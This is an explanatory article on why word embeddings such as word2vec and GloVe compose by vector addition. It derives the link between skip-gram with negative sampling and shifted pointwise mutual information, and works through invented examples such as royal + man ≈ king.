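# Why word embeddings compose by addition: the explanation from pointwise mutual information

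## Word vectors, co-occurrence and the observation to be explained

A word embedding is a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, that a model learns for a word from the text in which the word occurs. Words with related meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. More surprisingly, researchers at Google reported in 2013 that adding the vectors of two words, number by number, often gives a vector close to that of a word or phrase that combines both meanings. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, use the example of "royal" and "man", whose vectors add up to something near the vector of "king".

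This property is called additive compositionality. It is puzzling because the usual training methods, word2vec and GloVe, do not reward it. The leading explanation relies on pointwise mutual information, a statistic about pairs of words that is computed from counts.

### Words and their company

Linguists in the 1950s proposed that words which occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings, an idea now called the distributional hypothesis. J. R. Firth gave it its best-known form in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) quotes the line near its start. *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a textbook chapter, illustrates the idea with "ongchoi", a word borrowed from Cantonese. Someone who sees the word in sentences about garlic, rice and salty sauces, and has seen "spinach"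 and "chard" in similar sentences, can guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

A program can exploit the same regularity by counting. It moves a text window along the text, for instance one that reaches four words to the left and four to the right. The word at the centre is the target word, and the others in the window are its context words. Every pairing of a target with a context word adds one to a cell in a large table, which has a row for each target word and a column for each context word. Since every word takes its turn at the centre, the same word has both a row and a column. Jurafsky and Martin print a small corner of such a table, with counts from Wikipedia:

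| Target word | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is already a crude word vector. The fruits have large counts under "pie" and "sugar", while the other two words have large counts under "computer" and "data".

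The size of the window determines which nearby words count as a word's context. Short windows favour similarity between words of the same kind, while long ones favour similarity between words from the same topic. Jurafsky and Martin report a comparison in which a window of two words on each side placed "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, nearest to the names of other fictional schools. With five words on each side, its nearest words were "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and "half-blood".

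### Inner product and cosine

To compare two vectors, one multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. This is the inner product, written a · b, and it is large when both vectors have large values in the same places. It also grows with the length of the vectors, which is awkward, because frequent words have larger counts and so longer vectors. Cosine similarity removes the effect by dividing by both lengths:

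cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Dividing the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Using only the columns for "pie", "data" and "computer", the row for "cherry" is (442, 8, 2) and the row for "information" is (5, 3982, 3325). Their inner product is 40,716 and their lengths are about 442 and 5,188, so the cosine is 0.018. For "digital" and "information" it is 0.996. When researchers call two word vectors "close", they usually mean that their cosine is high.

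### Pointwise mutual information

Raw co-occurrence counts are a poor measure of association because common words appear near all kinds of words. In 15 million words of Associated Press news from 1987, Church and Hanks found "a" shortly before "doctors" 41 times but "nurses" shortly after "doctors" only 30 times, even though "doctors" is more closely related to "nurses" than to "a". To correct for this, we can compare how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance.

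Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of that ratio:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

Here p(w, c) is the share of all target–context pairs in which the target is w and the context word is c, p(w) is the share with w as the target, and p(c) is the share with c as the context word. If the two words occurred independently, p(w, c) would equal p(w) p(c). The measure comes from information theory, and Church and Hanks brought it to the study of word pairs. They used logarithms to base 2; the values here use natural logarithms, which changes only the scale. "Nurses" scores 7.4 with "doctors", and "a" scores 0.7. Church and Hanks describe a correction for window length that lowers both scores by 1.4. That leaves "a" at about −0.7, so it precedes "doctors" only about half as often as chance predicts.

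An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a corpus yields 1,000,000 target–context pairs. "Royal" is the target in 2,000 of them, and "throne" is the context word in 500. Chance alone would then produce 1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.0005 = 1 pair of "royal" with "throne". If the corpus contains 20 such pairs, the PMI is log 20, or about 3.0. Three more context words cover the other cases:

| Context word | Pairs with any target | Expected with "royal" | Observed with "royal" | PMI |
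|---|---|---|---|---|
| throne | 500 | 1 | 20 | log 20 ≈ 3.0 |
| the | 50,000 | 100 | 100 | log 1 = 0 |
| engine | 5,000 | 10 | 2 | log 0.2 ≈ −1.6 |
| gearbox | 500 | 1 | 0 | log 0, no finite value |

A positive PMI means that two words occur together more often than chance predicts. A PMI of zero means that they occur independently. For example, "the" occurs with "royal" five times as often as "throne" does, but exactly as often as its own frequency predicts, so its PMI with "royal" is 0. A negative PMI means that the words occur together less often than chance predicts. If we treat the Wikipedia counts above as a whole corpus, "cherry" and "computer" have a PMI of about −4.6, by the calculation in *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, an appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook.

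In the last row of the table, "royal" and "gearbox" never occur together, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Chance predicts only one co-occurrence, so its absence is hardly evidence that the words avoid each other. Most pairs of words in a vocabulary never occur together in a given corpus, and Levy and Goldberg point out in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that a full table of PMI values is therefore not well defined. One can add a small fake count to every cell, write 0 for the missing pairs, or write 0 for every negative value as well, but each of these fixes has drawbacks.

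Finite negative values are also unreliable. Church and Hanks consider two words that each occur ten times per million words. If the words were independent, the pair would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, but Church and Hanks's corpora were too small to estimate probabilities much below 10⁻⁷. They also ignored pairs they had seen five times or fewer, because small counts make the measure unstable.

A second way of writing the same quantity makes its later role easier to see. Dividing p(w, c) by p(w) gives p(c | w), the probability of finding c in the window given that w is the target. So

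PMI(w, c) = log [ p(c | w) / p(c) ]

In the example, "throne" makes up 0.05% of all context words but 1% of those around "royal". Seeing "royal" multiplies the probability of "throne" by 20, and their PMI is the logarithm of that factor. A word's PMI vector lists its PMI with every context word in the vocabulary.

### From long rows to short vectors

A PMI vector has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, which means 189,533 entries for the Wikipedia corpus that Levy and Goldberg used. Embeddings typically have between 50 and 1,000. The usual way to learn them is skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), the best-known form of word2vec. It starts with random vectors and goes through the corpus. For every real pair of target and context words, it draws k random context words, then adjusts the vectors to raise the inner product for the real pair and lower it for the random ones. Each word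 gets two vectors, v_w for its appearances as a target and u_c for its appearances as a context word. Most users keep only the target vectors. GloVe, the other widely used method, fits its vectors to the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts.

SGNS trains on the inner product of a target vector with a context vector, v_w · u_c, which reflects how readily the two words occur together. By contrast, the claim that the vector for "king" points in the same direction as the sum of the vectors for "royal" and "man" involves only target vectors. SGNS processes the corpus one target-context pair at a time and never adds two target vectors during training.

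### What Mikolov and colleagues saw

The idea of representing a phrase by adding its word vectors predates 2013. Turney (2014), in *Semantic Composition and Decomposition*, traces it to Landauer and Dumais in 1997 and notes the defect that a sum ignores word order, so "animal farm" and "farm animal" get the same vector. Even so, addition worked tolerably in a test Turney describes, in which a program had to pick the synonym of a two-word phrase from seven candidates, such as "cardiopathy" for "heart disease". Vector addition was right on 50.1% of 1,500 questions, compared with 14% for guessing. Vectors that treated each phrase as a single word reached 81.6%.

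The new observation was that addition worked well on skip-gram vectors, which were not trained to be added. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) first merged frequent phrases into single units, so that "Volga River" had its own vector, as "river" did. They then added pairs of vectors and listed the four vocabulary entries nearest to each sum. The nearest to "Czech" + "currency" was "koruna", the Czech currency. The nearest to "Vietnam" + "capital" was "Hanoi", followed by "Ho Chi Minh City". For "Russian" + "river", "Moscow" came first and "Volga River" second.

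These are five chosen examples, with no success rate over a larger set, and the third of those just quoted is a near miss. None of the lists contains either of the words added. The authors probably left them out, because a sum of two vectors nearly always lies close to both. If the two vectors have equal length and are at right angles, the sum's cosine with each is 0.71. The examples come from what the paper calls its best skip-gram model. The best model on its phrase tests was trained on about 33 billion words, with 1,000 dimensions and whole sentences as windows. It used hierarchical softmax, an alternative to negative sampling, so the most famous sums were probably not SGNS sums.

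Mikolov and colleagues offered a short reason for the effect. In the basic skip-gram model, the probability of context word c near target w is proportional to exp(v_w · u_c), so the logarithm of the probability is the inner product plus a constant. Put the sum of two target vectors into the same formula and the exponential splits:

exp((v_a + v_b) · u_c) = exp(v_a · u_c) × exp(v_b · u_c)

Adding the vectors therefore multiplies the two context distributions, up to a rescaling that makes the probabilities add to one. The product behaves like a logical AND, since a context word keeps a high probability only if both words make it likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Kremlin" has probability 0.01 near "Russian" and 0.0001 near "river", that the reverse is true of "canoe", and that "Caspian" has probability 0.004 near each. "Caspian" is not the most probable of the three near either word,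 but in the product it is sixteen times as probable as each of the others. A phrase that tends to appear near words like "Caspian", such as "Volga River", should then have a vector near the sum of the vectors for "Russian" and "river".

The multiplication is exact for that model, but the final step is less rigorous. Mikolov and colleagues say that "Volga River" often appears in the same sentence as "Russian" and "river". They do not show that its context distribution matches the product of the other two, or how much the vectors differ when it does not.

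A sum such as royal + man combines two meanings, and the expected answer is a word that has both. An analogy such as king − man + woman also subtracts a meaning, and the expected answer is "queen", which relates to "woman" as "king" does to "man".

The explanation from PMI has three links, any of which could fail. The first connects the training objective to PMI. Levy and Goldberg derived that SGNS, given enough dimensions, is at its optimum when v_w · u_c equals PMI(w, c) minus the constant log k. The second connects PMI to sums and involves no training. It concerns whether the PMI vector of "king" lies near the sum of those for "royal" and "man", and what accounts for the difference when it does not. The third is compression, because a relation between PMI vectors with many thousands of dimensions must still hold when they are reduced to a few hundred. Allen and Hospedales prove the relation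 between PMI vectors but assume that it still holds after compression in word2vec.

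## How skip-gram and GloVe come to encode PMI

Given a target word, the original skip-gram model assigns every word in the vocabulary a probability of appearing nearby. To make these probabilities add to one, it has to sum over the whole vocabulary at every training step, which Mikolov and colleagues put at 100,000 to 10 million terms. Negative sampling replaces this prediction with the easier task of telling whether a pair of words came from the corpus or from a random draw. This task connects skip-gram to PMI because the best guess about a pair depends on how many times more often it comes from the corpus than from the random draws.

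### Real pairs and random pairs

For each real pair of a target word w and a context word c, SGNS adjusts the vectors so as to increase

log σ(v_w · u_c) + Σ log σ(−v_w · u_r)

where the sum runs over the k random words r drawn for that pair. The function σ is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(3) is about 0.95 and σ(−3) is about 0.05. SGNS uses σ(v_w · u_c) as its estimate of the probability that the pair is real. Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), each term in the sum is the logarithm of the estimated probability that a random pair is random. The expression is therefore high when real pairs have large positive inner products and random pairs have large negative ones.

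Goldberg and Levy (2014) point out in *word2vec Explained* that, without the random pairs, a model could score almost perfectly by giving every word the same long vector. Once all inner products reach about 40, the estimated probability is practically 1 for every pair, but identical vectors carry no information about any word.

SGNS draws the random words from a noise distribution q. Mikolov and colleagues found values of k from 5 to 20 useful for small corpora, and values as low as 2 to 5 enough for large ones. Some of the random words will be real context words. For instance, SGNS will occasionally pair "royal" with "throne" at random and lower an inner product that it has just raised. These collisions do no harm. At the optimum, the upward and downward adjustments to each pair's inner product balance, and we can calculate the balance point from the counts alone.

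### The derivation

Let n(w, c) be the number of times the pair (w, c) occurs in the corpus, n(w) the number of pairs with w as the target, n(c) the number with c as the context word, and Z the total number of pairs. Suppose for now that SGNS draws random words in proportion to their frequency, so that q(c) = p(c) = n(c)/Z.

The derivation by Levy and Goldberg starts by collecting every term of the objective that contains one particular inner product, x = v_w · u_c. The real occurrences of the pair contribute log σ(x) a total of n(w, c) times. The random draws also contribute. The word w is the target in n(w) pairs, SGNS makes k draws for each of them, and each draw picks c with probability n(c)/Z. On average, then, c turns up as a random partner of w

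r(w, c) = k n(w) n(c) / Z

times, and each time contributes log σ(−x). The part of the objective that depends on x is therefore

n(w, c) log σ(x) + r(w, c) log σ(−x)

The next step is to treat x as a free variable, a number that can change without disturbing the inner product of any other pair. One can then maximise the expression separately for each pair. The derivative of log σ(x) is σ(−x), and that of log σ(−x) is −σ(x). Setting the derivative of the whole to zero gives

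n(w, c) σ(−x) = r(w, c) σ(x)

Because σ(x) / σ(−x) equals eˣ, this means that eˣ = n(w, c) / r(w, c). Written out, the ratio is

eˣ = [ n(w, c) Z / (n(w) n(c)) ] × 1/k

The part in square brackets is p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)), the ratio inside PMI. Taking logarithms yields the result:

v_w · u_c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Newell, Kenyon-Dean and Cheung (2019), in *Deconstructing and reconstructing word embedding algorithms*, rearrange the derivative in a way that shows why this point is a maximum. Apart from its sign, which depends on whether one maximises or minimises, it equals

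(n + r) × [ n / (n + r) − σ(x) ]

where n and r stand for the two counts. The fraction n / (n + r) is the share of the pair's appearances in training that are real, and σ(x) is the model's estimate of that share. If the estimate is too low, the derivative is positive and training raises x. If the estimate is too high, training lowers x. It stops when the two agree.

In the invented corpus of 1,000,000 pairs from the PMI example, "royal" occurs with "throne" 20 times, compared with the one time expected by chance. SGNS adds k times the number of pairings expected by chance, which is 5 when k = 5. Training therefore includes 25 pairings of the two words, of which 20, or 80%, are real. The sigmoid equals 0.8 at x = log 4, or about 1.4, which is the words' PMI, log 20, minus log 5. If the inner product x starts at 0, the derivative is 25 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 7.5, so x rises. If x overshoots to 3,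 the derivative is 25 × (0.8 − 0.95), or about −3.8, so x falls.

The same calculation for the other context words in the example gives:

| Context word | Real pairs with "royal" | Random pairs, k = 5 | Share real | Best inner product | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| throne | 20 | 5 | 80% | log 4 ≈ 1.4 | 3.0 |
| the | 100 | 500 | 17% | log 0.2 ≈ −1.6 | 0 |
| engine | 2 | 50 | 4% | log 0.04 ≈ −3.2 | −1.6 |
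| gearbox | 0 | 5 | 0% | no finite value | no finite value |

Every finite inner product is lower than the PMI by a shift of log 5, about 1.6. With k = 1, the shift would be log 1, which is zero.

The number k has a second role, which doesn't appear in the derivation because the derivation uses the average number of random pairs. A larger k also gives SGNS more draws from which to estimate the noise distribution, as *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, 2015) explains. A reviewer of the 2014 paper had asked which of the two roles matters. Levy and Goldberg replied that they had kept k at 1 and made several passes over the corpus, which supplies more random words without changing their ratio to the real ones. They reported that the number of passes had little effect on accuracy compared with changing k. This suggests that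 the ratio itself matters, although they gave no figures.

### Noise with an exponent of 0.75

In practice SGNS does not draw random words in proportion to their frequency. Mikolov and colleagues tried several noise distributions and got the best results by raising each word's frequency to the power 0.75 and rescaling:

q(c) = p(c)^0.75 / Σ p(c′)^0.75

They chose the exponent by experiment and gave no theoretical reason for it. The exponent makes common words less frequent among the random draws than in the corpus, and rare words more frequent.

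The derivation goes through as before, with r(w, c) = k n(w) q(c). The optimum becomes log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) q(c)) ] − log k, the form in which Naito, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Additive Compositionality*, state it. Separating out the PMI leaves an extra term:

v_w · u_c = PMI(w, c) + log [ p(c) / q(c) ] − log k

In the invented corpus, "the" is 100 times as frequent as "throne", but SGNS now draws it only about 32 times as often, since 100^0.75 ≈ 32. The extra term is therefore larger for "the" by log (100/32), or about 1.15. With plain frequencies, the inner product of "royal" with "throne" would exceed that with "the" by 3.0. The exponent reduces this difference to about 1.8.

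This correction may be useful because PMI gives very high values to rare context words that occur near a target even once, since p(c) in its denominator is tiny. Levy and colleagues point out that the exponent counteracts this by raising the chance of drawing rare words. When they used the same smoothing to build word vectors directly from counts, performance rose by more than three points per task on average.

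It also means that standard SGNS vectors do not remove word frequency completely. *To Know by the Company Words Keep* (Williams and Heidenreich, 2022) proves that in an idealised corpus where all words occur independently, so that every PMI is zero, the SGNS inner products would still vary with the logarithm of word frequency, multiplied by one minus the exponent (a quarter at the usual setting). This extra term depends only on the context word, so it works like a second shift and, like log k, is counted twice when one adds two word vectors.

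Word2vec also adjusts the counts in the formula. Before training, it deletes each occurrence of a frequent word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's frequency and t is typically about 10⁻⁵. A word that makes up 5% of the text keeps only about 1.4% of its occurrences. Levy and colleagues note that this happens before the program forms the windows, so the windows reach further along the original text. Word2vec also varies the window size at random, which gives nearby words more weight than distant ones. With a maximum of five words on each side, a word five positions away counts a fifth as much as a direct neighbour. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, express such details as weights on the real and random pairs. The optimum is then the logarithm of a reweighted ratio, so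 SGNS approximates the PMI of the corpus after these adjustments.

### GloVe and its biases

GloVe starts from the table of co-occurrence counts and uses no random pairs. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) motivate it with ratios of probabilities. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was about 12 times as likely to appear near "steam" as near "ice". The ratios were close to 1 for "water", which is related to both, and "fashion", which is related to neither. They wanted differences between word vectors to encode such ratios, which led them to v_w · u_c = log p(c | w) = log n(w, c) − log n(w).

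They then made two changes. The term log n(w) does not depend on c, so they replaced it with a bias, a single number a_w that the model learns for each target word. Since any word can serve as target or context, they added a matching bias b_c for each context word to make the formula symmetric. GloVe adjusts all these quantities to minimise a weighted sum of squared errors over all pairs:

Σ f(n(w, c)) × ( v_w · u_c + a_w + b_c − log n(w, c) )²

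The weight f(n) is (n/100)^0.75 for counts below 100, and 1 for counts of 100 or more. A pair that occurs once gets a weight of about 0.03, which keeps unreliable counts from dominating the fit. A pair that never occurs gets a weight of zero, so the fit never requires the logarithm of zero.

The loss is at its minimum when every squared error is zero. Since p(w, c) is n(w, c) divided by Z, this happens when

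log p(w, c) = v_w · u_c + a_w + b_c − log Z

PMI is log p(w, c) − log p(w) − log p(c). The inner product therefore equals PMI if the two biases add up to log p(w) + log p(c) + log Z, but the loss doesn't require them to.

For "royal" and "the", which occur together 100 times in the invented corpus, the inner product and the two biases must add up to log 100, or about 4.6. Three of the many ways to achieve this are:

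| Choice of biases | a for "royal" | b for "the" | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| log of count / √Z | 0.7 | 3.9 | 0, the PMI |
| log of count | 7.6 | 10.8 | −13.8, the PMI minus log Z |
| zero | 0 | 0 | 4.6, the log of the joint count |

All three fit the count perfectly. The vectors can also act as a bias. If one coordinate of every context vector is 1, the same coordinate of each target vector adds a fixed amount to all of that word's inner products, exactly as a_w does. Shi and Liu (2014), in *Linking GloVe with word2vec*, compare the two methods term by term and conclude that GloVe is more general. The frequency terms have fixed values in the SGNS optimum, whereas GloVe's biases "may or may not converge" to them.

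Shi and Liu trained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and compared the biases with the logarithms of the word counts. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) reports that the correlation rose to about 0.8 during training. Shi and Liu took this as evidence that GloVe in practice moves towards a shifted PMI.

Correlation is a weak test of this, however, because it does not change if one adds a constant to every bias or multiplies them all by the same positive number. It therefore cannot distinguish the first row of the table from the second. If the biases equal the log counts, as *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) assumes in its account of GloVe, the inner products fit PMI minus log Z, and log Z is large, at 13.8 even in this tiny corpus.

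Newell and colleagues found that trained biases are close to log (n(w)/√Z), the value that makes the inner product equal PMI. They stress that the optimum alone does not imply these values. They connect the result with the fact that PMI values for pairs that occur together are centred near zero, so the frequency terms account for nearly everything a bias could capture.

Williams and Heidenreich are more cautious because, in a comparison of this kind by Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, they see biases that grow somewhat faster than the logarithm of word frequency. If so, the biases subtract too much for common words, and the inner products must compensate. Whether GloVe encodes PMI therefore depends on how training divides the log co-occurrence counts between biases and vectors, and the evidence indicates that it encodes PMI approximately.

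### What the full softmax learns instead

The original skip-gram model uses a softmax, the formula that makes probabilities proportional to exp(v_w · u_c). Pennington and colleagues show what its loss amounts to when one groups identical pairs. For each target word, it is the cross-entropy between the true distribution p(c | w) and the model's estimate, a measure of mismatch that is lowest when the two are equal. So at the optimum

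v_w · u_c = log p(c | w) + a constant for each w

The constant is arbitrary, because adding the same number to all of a word's inner products leaves the probabilities unchanged. Williams and Heidenreich prove a version of this result without the constant, for all pairs with non-zero counts.

PMI is log p(c | w) − log p(c), so the softmax model lacks the second term, which corrects for how common the context word is. In the invented corpus, "the" makes up 5% of the words around "royal", and "throne" makes up 1%. The softmax model should give "the" a higher inner product with "royal" than "throne" has, by log 5, or 1.6. At the SGNS optimum, with negative samples drawn according to plain word frequencies, the inner product for "throne" is higher by 3.0.

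The correction comes from the noise distribution. SGNS encodes the ratio of real to random pairs, so if it draws random words in proportion to their frequency, that frequency ends up in the denominator. If it drew all words equally often, q(c) would be constant, and the optimum would be log p(c | w) plus a constant, as in the softmax model. Raising word frequency to the power 0 in the noise distribution therefore gives conditional probability, and raising it to the power 1 gives PMI. The usual exponent of 0.75 gives a result between the two, nearer to PMI.

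Mikolov and colleagues developed negative sampling by simplifying noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique that also trains a model to separate real examples from random ones. Noise-contrastive estimation includes the known noise probabilities in the calculation, so the model does not have to encode them and its output approximates the true conditional probability. Mikolov and colleagues dropped the noise probabilities from the calculation because they wanted good vectors and did not need conditional probabilities. Allen (2022) observes in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* that this change, which was meant to save computation, altered what the vectors encode.

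This complicates the history of the explanation, because Mikolov and colleagues reasoned from the softmax. Their best phrase model used a hierarchical softmax, which arranges the vocabulary as the leaves of a binary tree and learns a vector for each branching point. The model has no context vectors u_c, so Levy and Goldberg's result does not apply to it directly.

### Conditions of the result

The equation v_w · u_c = PMI(w, c) − log k describes the best possible solution, and training may not find it. Goldberg and Levy note that with either the target vectors or the context vectors fixed, learning the others is ordinary logistic regression, a convex problem with no inferior local optima. SGNS learns both together, which removes this guarantee. Levy and Goldberg found that with 1,000 dimensions and k = 5, the objective reached by trained vectors was still about 7% away from its theoretical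 optimum. Part of that gap arises because the equation assumes that each inner product can vary freely, which would require about as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary. Karkada and colleagues describe this assumption as "always violated in practice".

The equation also requires every pair to occur at least once. For "royal" and "gearbox", which never occur together, the part of the objective that depends on their inner product x is 5 log σ(−x), from the five random pairs. This term keeps rising as x falls towards minus infinity, but the gains soon become tiny. It is about −3.5 at x = 0 and −0.03 at x = −5, and it cannot exceed 0. Levy and colleagues therefore consider the loss from stopping at a value such as −5 negligible. SGNS vectors can represent the fact that two words never occur together without any infinite entries, but the formula gives no finite value for the inner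 product of such a pair.

GloVe skips these pairs. Pennington and colleagues report that zeros make up 75% to 95% of the co-occurrence table, depending on the corpus and vocabulary. The inner products for those cells result from fitting the other cells. Allen and Hospedales avoid the problem by assuming a corpus and context window large enough that every probability they use is greater than zero. They also drop the shift and work with vectors whose inner products equal PMI exactly.

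## Why adding PMI vectors expresses "and"

If inner products equal PMI exactly, as Allen and Hospedales assume, then whether word vectors add depends on whether PMI values add, which depends only on the probabilities of words in text. PMI values do add under two independence assumptions, and the proof takes a few lines.

### The derivation

Let w₁ and w₂ be the words whose vectors we add, such as "royal" and "man", and let w be a word that combines their meanings, such as "king". Because PMI treats its two words alike, we can also write it as

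PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w | c) / p(w) ]

Assume first that w₁ and w₂ occur independently, so that the probability of finding both in a window is p(w₁) p(w₂). Assume also that they are independent among the windows that contain any particular context word c, where the probability of finding both is p(w₁ | c) p(w₂ | c). Neither assumption implies the other. Two coin tosses are independent, for example, but once we know that they came out the same, each determines the other. Finally, assume that w occurs as the conjunction of the two words, with the probability of both together:

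p(w | c) = p(w₁ | c) p(w₂ | c) for every c

p(w) = p(w₁) p(w₂)

Naito and colleagues take this pair of equations as their definition of AND. Dividing the upper equation by the lower gives

p(w | c) / p(w) = [ p(w₁ | c) / p(w₁) ] × [ p(w₂ | c) / p(w₂) ]

and taking logarithms gives

PMI(w, c) = PMI(w₁, c) + PMI(w₂, c)

The same steps work for three or more words.

Taken literally, the equation for p(w) gives implausible word frequencies. If "royal" made up one word in 10,000 and "man" one in 1,000, "king" would have to be one word in 10 million, and it is far more common than that in ordinary English. The derivation still works if "king" is more frequent than the equation requires by the same factor everywhere. If it is 500 times as frequent overall and 500 times as frequent near every context word, the factor of 500 cancels in the division. Allen and Hospedales likewise point out that a word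 can stand in for a set of words without being as frequent as the set, as long as the same words tend to appear around it.

### Royal, man and king

An invented example shows what the addition does. The only context words are "duke", "tiara", "beard" and "saucepan", and all four are equally common overall. "Duke" and "tiara" are 1.5 times as frequent near "royal" as they are overall, while "beard" and "saucepan" are half as frequent. "Duke" and "beard" are 1.5 times as frequent near "man" as they are overall, while "tiara" and "saucepan" are half as frequent.

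| Context word | Ratio for "royal" | Ratio for "man" | Product, for "king" | PMI with "royal" | PMI with "man" | Sum, for "king" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| duke | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| tiara | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.41 | −0.69 | −0.29 |
| beard | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| saucepan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −1.39 |

The last column is the sum of the two before it, apart from rounding, and also the logarithm of the product. Multiplying each product by 1/4 gives the induced distribution of "king", the probabilities of the context words given that "king" has occurred: 56% for "duke", 19% each for "tiara" and "beard", and 6% for "saucepan". Only "duke" is more frequent than usual near "king", because it is the only context word that has a positive PMI with both "royal" and "man". "Tiara" has a positive PMI with "royal", but its negative PMI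 with "man" outweighs this.

The sum therefore expresses "and". Each PMI value measures how much a word raises or lowers the probability of a context word. Because PMI is a logarithm, adding the values multiplies these factors, which is how independent pieces of evidence combine. Averaging the two distributions, which corresponds to "royal or man", would instead leave "duke" at 1.5.

The four percentages add up to 100% (before rounding) because the products average exactly 1, which follows from the independence assumptions. If two words are independent given each context word, the average of the products, weighted by p(c), equals p(w₁, w₂) / (p(w₁) p(w₂)), which is 1 when the words are also independent overall. If "regal" had the same ratios as "royal", the products for the pair would be 2.25, 2.25, 0.25 and 0.25, with an average of 1.25. Independence given each context word would then imply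 that the two words occur together 25% more often than chance predicts, so they cannot satisfy both assumptions. The exact identity of Allen and Hospedales needs error terms to cover such pairs.

### From PMI values to embeddings

So far only PMI values add. To carry the result over to embeddings, we replace each PMI value with an inner product:

v_w · u_c = (v_w₁ + v_w₂) · u_c for every c

The vectors v_w and v_w₁ + v_w₂ therefore have the same inner product with every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, meaning that no direction is at right angles to all of them, then the two vectors are equal.

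The example needs only two dimensions. Let v_royal be (1, 0) and v_man be (0, 1), and let each context vector list the word's PMI with "royal" and with "man". "Duke" is then (0.41, 0.41), "tiara" (0.41, −0.69), "beard" (−0.69, 0.41) and "saucepan" (−0.69, −0.69). The only vector whose inner products with these four equal the PMI values of "king" is (1, 1), which is v_royal + v_man. But if "duke" and "saucepan" were the only context words, both context vectors would lie on the same diagonal line. The vector (2, 0) would then have the same inner products with them as (1, 1), so "king" could lie far from the sum even if its PMI values were right.

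Allen and Hospedales assume the spanning condition and call it reasonable, since the number of dimensions can be chosen freely and is much smaller than the number of words. With a few hundred dimensions and 100,000 context vectors, the condition will almost always hold.

### Paraphrase as the closest distribution

The derivation presupposes a word that is exactly the conjunction of the others. Real vocabularies rarely contain one, so a theory also needs a way to say which word comes closest. Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, supplied one. They compare the induced distribution of a set of words with that of each word in the vocabulary, and define the paraphrase of the set as the word with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence). For distributions P and Q this is

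D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) log [ P(c) / Q(c) ]

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average of log(P(w)/Q(w)) over context words w drawn from P. *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*, which uses it to compare words, notes that it is never negative, is zero only if the distributions are equal, and is not symmetric. KL divergence also requires Q to be positive wherever P is, a condition that raw counts usually violate.

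In the example, P is the distribution given both "royal" and "man". The divergence is 0 for "king", so "king" is the paraphrase. It is 0.13 for "royal" alone and 0.55 for "queen", where the preferences of "man" are replaced by their opposites. If P and Q were swapped, the figure for "royal" would be 0.14.

Gittens and colleagues put the set's distribution first. Allen and Hospedales explain that, with this order, if we collected a very long list of context words found near "royal" and "man" together, the paraphrase would be the single word that makes the list most probable. The opposite order would pick the word whose own contexts the set best explains.

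### The theorem and its condition

Gittens and colleagues work with the original softmax version of skip-gram, in which p(c | w) is proportional to exp(v_w · u_c). (They call the word at the centre of the window the context word; the notation here follows the rest of this text.) Their more general result concerns the average context vector that each distribution produces. If a vector v_w minimises the divergence from a set of m words, then

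Σ p(c | w) u_c = Σ p(c | w₁, …, w_m) u_c

Moving v_w in a direction raises the probability of context words whose vectors point that way. If the set's average context vector differs from the word's, moving v_w slightly in the direction from the word's average to the set's reduces the divergence. The best vector makes the two averages equal. Finding it means solving a system of non-linear equations, and the solution is generally not the sum of the word vectors.

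Their second theorem states that the answer is the sum if all words are equally frequent. To see why frequency matters, we need the induced distribution of a set. By Bayes' rule, and assuming that the words are independent given c,

p(c | w₁, …, w_m) ∝ p(c) × p(w₁ | c) × … × p(w_m | c)

where ∝ means "is proportional to, as c varies". Bayes' rule also turns each p(wᵢ | c) into p(c | wᵢ) p(wᵢ) / p(c). The factors p(wᵢ) do not depend on c, so they drop out, but each of the m words contributes a division by p(c). Together with the p(c) already there, this leaves

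p(c | w₁, …, w_m) ∝ p(c)^(1−m) × p(c | w₁) × … × p(c | w_m)

Each p(c | wᵢ) already reflects how common c is in general. Multiplying m of them counts this frequency m times, and the factor p(c)^(1−m) removes the m − 1 extra counts.

Adding softmax vectors multiplies the distributions p(c | wᵢ) but does not remove the surplus. If every context word has the same frequency, the surplus is a constant, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one removes it. The sum of the vectors then reproduces the set's distribution exactly, with a divergence of zero. This happens in the table above, where each context word had a probability of 1/4.

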